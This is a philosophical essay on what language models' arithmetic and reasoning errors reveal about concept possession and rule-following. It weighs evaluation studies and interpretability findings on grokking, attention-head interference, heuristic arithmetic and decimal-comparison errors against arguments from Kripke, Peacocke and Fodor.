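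The requirements for fully possessing a concept are clearest for logical words. Peacocke holds that anyone who has the concept of conjunction must find certain inferences compelling because of their form, an account Fodor quotes and criticises in *Unpacking a dog*. Suppose someone agrees that it is cold and wet but sees no reason to conclude that it is cold. We would doubt that he understood "and", however well he defined it.

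Peacocke later allowed for more error. According to Verdejo's *Fully Understanding Concept Possession* (2018), Peacocke came to think that people often rely on an *implicit conception*, which guides their use of a concept even if they can't put it into words. For example, Newton and Leibniz reasoned well about limits more than a century before Weierstrass gave the modern definition. An implicit conception can contain mistakes, but Peacocke expects it to be correct within a core of cases. In Verdejo's example, someone might systematically count sofas as chairs and still have the concept *chair*. John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, believed that atoms were indivisible, but Verdejo argues that he must have had the concept *atom*, because otherwise we could not disagree with him about whether atoms can be divided.

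On this view, the models' correct definitions count for less than they do under Mancoridis and colleagues' keystones. The models gave good definitions but did not apply them reliably, unlike Newton and Leibniz, who used their concepts well without a definition. If having a concept depends on getting core cases right, a definition helps only if the model uses it to judge examples.

It is not obvious which cases are core. Fodor objects that having the concept *dog* brings many abilities with it, such as inferring that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, and that nobody knows how to separate the abilities that make up the concept from those that merely come with it. He thinks even the inference from "dog" to "animal" might fail if dogs turned out to be Martian robots.

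A rough idea of a concept's core is enough for judging errors. We can call a case core if people who have the concept hardly ever get it wrong under fair conditions. An error on such a case is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks the concept. Accepting a sonnet as a haiku would be such an error, but miscounting the syllables in a line that contains "fire" would not, because some people pronounce the word with one syllable and others with two.

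Many of the concepts in the potemkin experiments have no sharp boundary, and the overall scores count errors on clear and doubtful cases alike. For the psychological biases, an analyst could separate these cases by how far the three psychologists agreed. An error on a post where all three agreed is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the concept than an error where they split two to one. The game theory concepts, by contrast, have exact definitions. A strategy is strictly dominant if it does better than every alternative whatever the other players do, so a model that calls a strategy dominant when it plainly does worse against one reply has misapplied the central part of the concept. It may still have misread a number, so an experimenter should also ask it which of the two payoffs is larger.

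### Giving a model the rule

Experimenters can also state the rule themselves and test whether a model applies it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) did this for addition and geometry in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. They start from Kripke's argument about plus and quus. They argue that a model's training data are a finite record of how people use words and that a benchmark adds only finitely many cases, so good results can't establish that a model has acquired the rule. They propose testing whether models can form general rules (abstraction) and apply a procedure repeatedly to its own output (recursion).

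Barman and colleagues draw on Kripke to argue that earlier tests of particular rules show only that a model has mastered another finite set of uses. This proves too much, because a sceptic can say the same of their own tests and of every exam a person has passed. Their better argument is empirical: a system that has a rule should get gradually worse as problems grow, because of limits such as memory, whereas one that has learned patterns tied to its training should fail abruptly just outside it. When they trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on sums of up to 20 digits, it got 76% right within that range and none right at 21 or 22 digits.

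They also trained a copy of the model with extra labels that showed which digits belonged in the same column but gave no help with carrying. It got 92% right within the range and 73% at 21 or 22 digits. The collapse without these labels therefore came largely from how the model kept track of positions, and a model can fail at that regardless of what it has learned about carrying.

In the test of abstraction, models read a word problem and wrote a general formula for it. One problem is about a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the formula is (a − b − c) × d. The models then applied their own formula to a new story with different quantities. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of these formulas correctly to ordinary quantities but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits.

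This is a clear case of stating a rule correctly and applying it wrongly. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the large quantities already matched to their roles, but no formula, it solved 45% of the problems, about the same as the 43% it solved using its own formulas. Most of the difficulty seems to lie in the arithmetic rather than in understanding how the eggs relate to the money.

Barman and colleagues gave a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step instructions that combined up to five simple operations. It got 99.6% of the individual calculations right when they stood alone, but only 27.5% of the combined problems when it had to give just the final answer. When the same instructions also asked for the intermediate results, it got 97.2% right. Writing out the steps removed nearly all the errors, so a missing rule is unlikely to explain them here either.

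### Right answers by another route

The test of recursion had a different result. Barman and colleagues gave each model a procedure for adding two numbers, A and B, with a carry C and an output O. At each step, the model adds the last digits of A and B and the carry. It puts the last digit of the result at the front of O, updates C, and removes the last digits of A and B. For 95 + 17, the states are:

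| Step | A | B | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Nothing is left to add, so the remaining carry goes at the front and the answer is 112. The models had to write out every state and then the sum, for 100 problems at each length.

Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right at five digits and 39% at 35 digits, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the procedure. That number is uncertain, because Barman and colleagues also write that a looser way of scoring "still yields no correct execution", which doesn't fit the figure of 24. Across all lengths, Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps but got the carry right in only 49.4%, which it could have matched by always writing 0. For 55,900 + 40,560, it put a 0 at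 the front of O at every step and arrived at a state that gives 100,000, but then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

Something other than the written steps must have produced that answer. Of the model's 594 correct answers, only 28 matched the result of its own final state. It could hardly have memorised so many sums, so it presumably added the numbers the way it does when it isn't given a procedure. A pupil made to use a method she disliked might likewise work out the sum in her head and fill in the boxes with something that looked like working.

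Adding correctly requires only getting the right sum, while following the stated procedure also requires taking the right steps. Qwen3-32B's answers to short problems are good evidence that it can add, but its written states are good evidence that it usually didn't follow the procedure. Its wrong steps therefore don't show that it can't add, and we also can't infer from its right answers that it can apply a stated rule. An experimenter who wants to diagnose a model's errors from its written working, as teachers do with pupils, should first check that the working leads to the answer.

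Whether it matters how a system reaches its answers depends on what we mean by understanding. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations and is right 83% of the time. The other uses Newton's formula, which ignores air friction, and is right 76% of the time. The look-up system understands falling objects better if understanding means performing well, but the formula system does if it means having the right internal structure. Qwen3-32B probably has a general method for adding, though not the one it was asked to use, so it doesn't neatly match either system.

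The procedure may have helped Qwen3-32B even though the model didn't follow it. At 35 digits, the model got 39% right with the procedure, 26% when asked only for the answer, and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. Listing A and B with one fewer digit each time may have made the columns easier to find, but the experiment doesn't test this. The other models nearly always did worse with the procedure than with the better of the other two prompts.

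Qwen3-32B does apply stated rules in some tasks. Barman and colleagues also gave models explicit criteria in geometry, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line, and checked every derivation that led to a right answer. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0% of the questions correctly, and 61.6% correctly with a sound derivation. For OLMo-2-32B, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so OLMo-2-32B may have guessed many of its other right answers.

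The ten models that Barman and colleagues tested were far weaker than the best models available when the paper appeared. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. The models in the potemkin experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. The error rates in both papers are therefore poor guides to how often the best models make such errors now.

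It is also unclear why Qwen3-32B filled in the carries so badly. It may have misinterpreted what C and O were for, or lost track of them while copying A and B. An experimenter could test this by giving it a single state from the middle of a sum and asking for the next one. If it usually got the carry right, that would suggest it had interpreted the instruction correctly but failed to follow the procedure through a whole sum. If it again wrote 0 whatever the digits were, it probably did not interpret the instruction as being about carrying.

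## What the inside of a network shows about its errors

Smith, who never carries, answers 85 to 36 + 59. A language model might give the same answer for a different reason. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets this sum right. Some parts of the network estimate that the answer is around 92, while others use only the last digits to work out that it ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If the estimate were 89 instead, the nearest would be 85, and the model would answer as if it had forgotten to carry, though its method doesn't involve carrying.

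A teacher could eventually tell the two apart by setting more sums, because Smith's wrong answers are always too low, while a bad estimate can also be too high. With a network, unlike with a schoolchild, we can also use the other method Wittgenstein mentioned, which is to examine how the apparatus is built.

### Circuits and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and neurons, which respond to patterns in that information. The heads and neurons add their results to a shared running total, from which the model computes its probabilities for the next token. A *circuit* is a set of these parts that together do a particular job, such as adding numbers.

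Millière and Rathkopf warn that a circuit researchers find in a network may contribute little to what the network does. To check, researchers *intervene* by changing one part while the network is running and seeing what happens to the answer. For example, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues gave models problems such as 226 − 68 and replaced one part's output with its output for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model then became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part contributed to the answer.

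An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. When researchers suppress one of the heads that GPT-2 Small uses to copy a name into a sentence, other heads take over. Queloz and Beckmann therefore warn against a "localisation fallacy": finding one correct circuit, seeing that it is inactive in some other case, and concluding that no correct circuit is active there.

### Memorised answers that spoil a general method

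In what Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic interference*, a network has learned how to solve a problem but another process inside it gets in the way. Their main example comes from an early study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers start again at 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

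The network soon got every training problem right but did badly on problems it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training problems, its accuracy on the unseen ones jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score of

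cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k sets the size of each step around the circle. The right answer scores 1, the maximum. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer that is off by one would score about −2.

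To see how this circuit developed, the researchers measured how well the network did at each stage of training without the five circles, and how well it did with only those circles. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and the circles played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the circles did more and more damage, even on problems the network had memorised, so it was coming to rely on them. But its results on new problems barely changed during this period. They improved only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as training removed the memorised answers.

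For thousands of passes, then, the network contained much of a general method for addition and still did badly on new sums. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) say in *A Toy Model of Universality* that "noise" from the memorised answers heavily hampered the general method. But the circles also kept improving during the last stage, so the memorised answers may not have been the only obstacle. Someone who saw only the network's answers would have concluded that it had memorised its training problems and learned nothing else. But the researchers knew which five circles to look for only because they had seen the finished network.

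*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Its networks learned from examples with so many wrong answers that they never generalised and got only 0.40% of problems right. Their weights still contained traces of the correct method, and idealised networks built from these traces got 95.8% right. However, some of this success came from the researchers, who put the traces together. Guardo's remark that owning the bricks is very different from owning the house applies here, because the original networks never used the traces to add correctly.

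### Circuits that correct one another

Millière and Rathkopf also cite another early study, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), as evidence that circuits in a fully trained network can interfere with each other. But its main results show circuits helping each other. Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 59. Some of these networks found the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and used its direction from the centre to identify the sum, rather than using rotation. This method fails when the numbers are on opposite sides, because the halfway point is then the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, but their sums are different.

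When the researchers left one such network with a single circle, it got only 32.8% of problems right. Its errors were systematic, since they depended on how far apart the two numbers were. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A circuit can therefore make systematic errors that the whole network does not, and a researcher who studied only that circuit would misdiagnose the network.

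### Counting brackets

The best-documented case of interference in language models involves brackets in computer code. Every opening bracket needs a closing one, so a line that begins "print(str(str(425" needs three closing brackets. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven older models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, on lines that needed one to four closing brackets. All seven models got every one- and two-bracket line right, but the four GPT-2 models got every four-bracket line wrong.

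For each attention head, the researchers checked which of the four possible answers its output favoured. Most accurate heads were accurate on only one kind of line, but one head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost every time on all four kinds, while the whole model averaged 96%. They then ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by a number between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, boosting 10 of its 1,200 heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%.

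Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones, where "sound" means at least 70% accurate on two or more of the four kinds of line. This is convincing for CodeLlama, which has a head that handles all four kinds, but less so for GPT-2 XL, where no head reached 70% on all four. The researchers also used the right answers to choose which heads to boost. With 1,200 to choose from, they may have assembled a bracket counter that the network did not have before. They tested it on new lines, but these differed from the old ones only in a three-digit number, which does not affect the brackets.

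As a control, the researchers could use the same procedure to look for heads that favour a wrong rule, such as always leaving one bracket open. If boosting those heads also made the network follow the wrong rule almost perfectly, the original result would be weak evidence of which rule the network had. Some evidence suggests that the procedure can't produce just any skill. When Rai and colleagues tried it on arithmetic, it raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong.

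### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In 2024 the research organisation Transluce studied a well-known mistake by language models, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. To find out what individual neurons do, it used written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues had produced these descriptions with another language model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). When Transluce suppressed neurons connected with apparently unrelated topics, such as Bible verses, the model's claim weakened.

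Bible verses may be relevant to the mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.8. Read as chapter and verse, 9.11 comes after 9.8, because verse 11 comes after verse 8. The wrong answer would then follow a rule that is correct for a different task. This is like a capture error, such as driving straight home when one meant to stop at the shop. It also shows that an execution failure and a misunderstanding can be hard to separate inside a network, because the network may contain both rules while the wrong one controls the answer.

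The evidence for this diagnosis is only suggestive, because the descriptions of the neurons could be wrong, and suppressing the neurons might simply make the model more inclined to say "9.8". An experimenter could check by asking the model whether 9.12 or 9.11 is larger, since 9.12 is the later verse and also the larger decimal. If the neurons interfere by treating decimals as verses, suppressing them should not change the answer to this question.

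### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the language models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple patterns that together favour the right answer, rather than with a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They tested four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems with numbers small enough to be single tokens. By their measure, the circuit they found accounted for 96% of the models' performance, and about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get the answers right. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, responds to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and makes numbers in that range slightly more likely. For 226 − 68, several such neurons together favour 158.

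If so, a wrong answer may just result from heuristics combining badly, with no underlying rule that the model failed to apply. That would support the no-rule reading. However, the researchers located the circuit using only problems the models got right, so their finding doesn't directly show how errors arise.

Rough heuristics can also combine into an exact method, as when "around 92" and "ends in 5" together give 95. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for inferring from one crude heuristic that the whole process is unsound. They also cite work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts this to February. This reuse would be unlikely if the model had only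 a collection of separate tricks. The evidence of rough heuristics may still be compatible with this finding, since the shared neurons represent numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and one neuron's part in this could look like a simple heuristic.

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-2-2b adds all numbers the same way. They gave it 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number, and identified the attention heads that mattered for each kind. They describe the model as switching algorithms between, for example, four-digit and eight-digit addition. In their results, though, the important heads depended mostly on whether the two numbers had the same length and whether either had only one digit. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first.

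The rule for addition makes none of these distinctions. But people also use different methods for 4,712 + 3 and 4,712 + 3,918, and we don't conclude that they mean something different by "+". Sun and colleagues did not work out what the heads compute, so different heads might carry out the same algorithm. Switching between two circuits is no evidence that the model lacks the rule if both give the correct sum, but it matters if one makes errors that the other doesn't.

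### A network that has trouble with yellow

Behaviour alone provides the clearest evidence that irrelevant features can affect a network's answers. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a small network that learns miniature languages from examples. Some made-up words stand for coloured discs, and others are instructions, such as "repeat the previous disc three times". Lake and Baroni described their best version as "perfectly systematic" and presented it as an answer to a challenge by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks do not explain why related abilities come together, such as why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John".

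In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested that version on 100 new strings of words with the same grammar. They tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25. In one string they examined closely, the network had to apply instructions to a colour it had seen only on its own. Its accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Changing the order of the examples raised its accuracy on yellow to 41%.

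These results count against the network's having the rule because the rule doesn't depend on colour. Someone who knows how to repeat a disc three times can do it with any disc. If the network's answers came from a state that produced what the rule requires in every case, swapping yellow for green would make no difference. To predict its answers, we have to know the colour as well as the rule, so the rule is at best part of the explanation. Smith's errors, by contrast, depend on whether a column reaches 10, which matters to addition.

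The network might have the rule but represent the word "yellow" badly, just as a person with poor eyesight can know how to copy a pattern and still make mistakes. An experimenter could test this by replacing the network's internal state for "yellow" with its state for "green". If the errors disappeared, the fault would probably lie in how the network represents "yellow".

This defence doesn't apply to another of the failures. The network's training included instructions to produce between two and eight discs. It could not learn an instruction to repeat a disc nine times, or even to repeat it once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any instructions to produce four discs, it could not reliably repeat a disc four times, though its training included three and five. They expect people would have no such difficulty, but did not test this. Lake and Baroni's network is much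 smaller and more specialised than a language model, so these results don't show that language models have the same weakness.

### Competence, or only fragile competence?

A network may contain a correct circuit whose output other parts usually suppress. Millière and Rathkopf argue that such a network still has a competent mechanism, because researchers can separate the correct circuit from the process that interferes with it. This is their reply to the objection that a suppressed circuit shows only fragile competence.

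Separability alone seems too weak a test, because a large network has an enormous number of possible combinations of parts, and some of them may compute a given function by accident. Boghossian argued that a Volkswagen Golf doesn't have the power to overtake a Bentley just because it could do so with a stronger engine. However, a Golf with its handbrake on does have the power to move, because releasing the brake adds nothing to the engine. The question about any intervention is therefore whether it removes an obstacle to an ability the network already has or adds the ability. Removing the memorised answers from Nanda's network looks like removing an obstacle, at least late in training, when the network already relied on its circles. Rebuilding a network from traces in the weights looks much more like adding an ability. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL is somewhere in between.

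We also have other evidence that a person who drives past the shop knows where it is. He can give directions, and he is annoyed when he gets home. Before its accuracy jumped, Nanda's network only did addition, and it did badly on new sums, so the circuit was the only evidence of its competence.

Queloz and Beckmann avoid a yes-or-no answer by distinguishing the *depth* of a model's understanding from its *hold*. Depth is how accurate and general the model's circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model uses that circuitry correctly and bases its answers on it. Their best example is a network that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. The network nearly always chose legal turns, but some of its routes implied impossible streets. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was very far from having the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas later recovered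 an accurate map from inside the network, but found that it often failed to track the taxi's position on that map during unfamiliar kinds of trip.

An earlier paper by Beckmann and Queloz, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), distinguishes three levels of understanding. At the first, a model has a single internal state that responds to the same thing in many forms, such as the Golden Gate Bridge named in different languages or shown in pictures. At the second, it connects such states into facts. At the third, it has a compact circuit for the principle behind many facts, as Nanda's network eventually did. A model can use all three at once, along with cruder shortcuts, so its errors on a topic may come from a lower level than its best answers.

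The depth of a model's understanding and its hold on the output describe these cases better than "competent" or "incompetent" does. A model with no correct circuit needs to learn one, whereas a model whose correct circuit has a weak hold on the output may only need training in when to use it. Anyone relying on the model's answers needs both depth and hold, because a deep understanding is of little use to them if it rarely controls the output.

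### Whether the method must be a human one

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs from ours, however well it works. On this assumption, a model that adds by rotating points around five circles lacks real competence at addition, because people don't learn to add that way. They argue that the method should be judged by whether it is robust and general.

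This seems right for addition. The rule determines which answer is correct but not how to reach it, which is why a person can use an abacus. Nanda's finished network was almost perfect on problems it had never seen, and its circles explain why. It would be unreasonable to say it had no method for adding modulo 113 just because it didn't carry. Some tasks do specify a method, though, as Barman and colleagues' adding procedure did.

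The charge of chauvinism is a weaker defence of the bag of heuristics, because a critic can object that each heuristic covers only a limited range of numbers, which would be just as much a fault in a person. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe promote answers that are single tokens, which in Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000. A system with only these heuristics would have no way to continue beyond that, much as quus stops behaving like addition at 57. Finding out whether a model has a more general method for longer numbers would require studying its other circuits, because its unfamiliar way of handling short ones doesn't settle the question.

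### Kripke's broken machine

Kripke thought that which of a calculating machine's answers are faults depends on what its designer intended, not on the machine alone, because a real machine can malfunction. Blackburn's two identical calculators illustrate the same point. The argument also seems to apply to the suggestion that a circuit is the fact Kripke's sceptic asked for, since seeing that a network adds would save us from guessing which function it computes from a list of its answers.

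Nanda's network removes the finitude problem but not the error problem. It has only 12,769 possible inputs and a computer can run them all, so there are no unchecked sums on which it could follow some strange function instead of addition. We say that, halfway through training, the network has a rule for addition and memorised answers interfere with it. The sceptic could say instead that its rule is whatever function fits all its outputs, and that the circles interfere with that rule. Nothing in the weights labels some parts as the rule and others as the fault. Queloz and Beckmann's definition of good circuitry relies on "an independently specified standard", so it assumes an answer to the sceptic's question.

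Training might supply the standard for what counts as an error. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training is a form of selection, so it can give a network's internal states functions, much as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood. If a state has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, it is in error when it activates for something else, whatever the developers intended.

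But selection also works on finitely many cases. Nanda's network trained on fewer than 4,000 problems, and countless functions agree with addition on all of them. A defender can reply that training not only rewarded right answers but also penalised large weights. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never moved from memorising to the general method without this penalty or something like it. Lewis thought that the best interpretation of a speaker favours natural functions. Here the training process itself, by penalising large weights, favoured the general method over the memorised answers.

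But a preference for small weights explains why the network came to add without making addition the correct standard for it. Training rewarded the networks that learned from wrong answers for giving those answers, so if training sets the standard, they were right to give them. Yet their weights have the structure of addition.

An experimenter usually doesn't have to settle this, because her question sets the standard for a correct answer. When she asks a model for 36 + 59, she wants the sum, and a circuit can help her find out why the model answered 85. The standard can change while the network stays the same. If she asks whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, the right answer is 9.8, but the same neurons that caused the model to choose 9.11 may help it answer correctly when she asks which of two Bible verses comes later.
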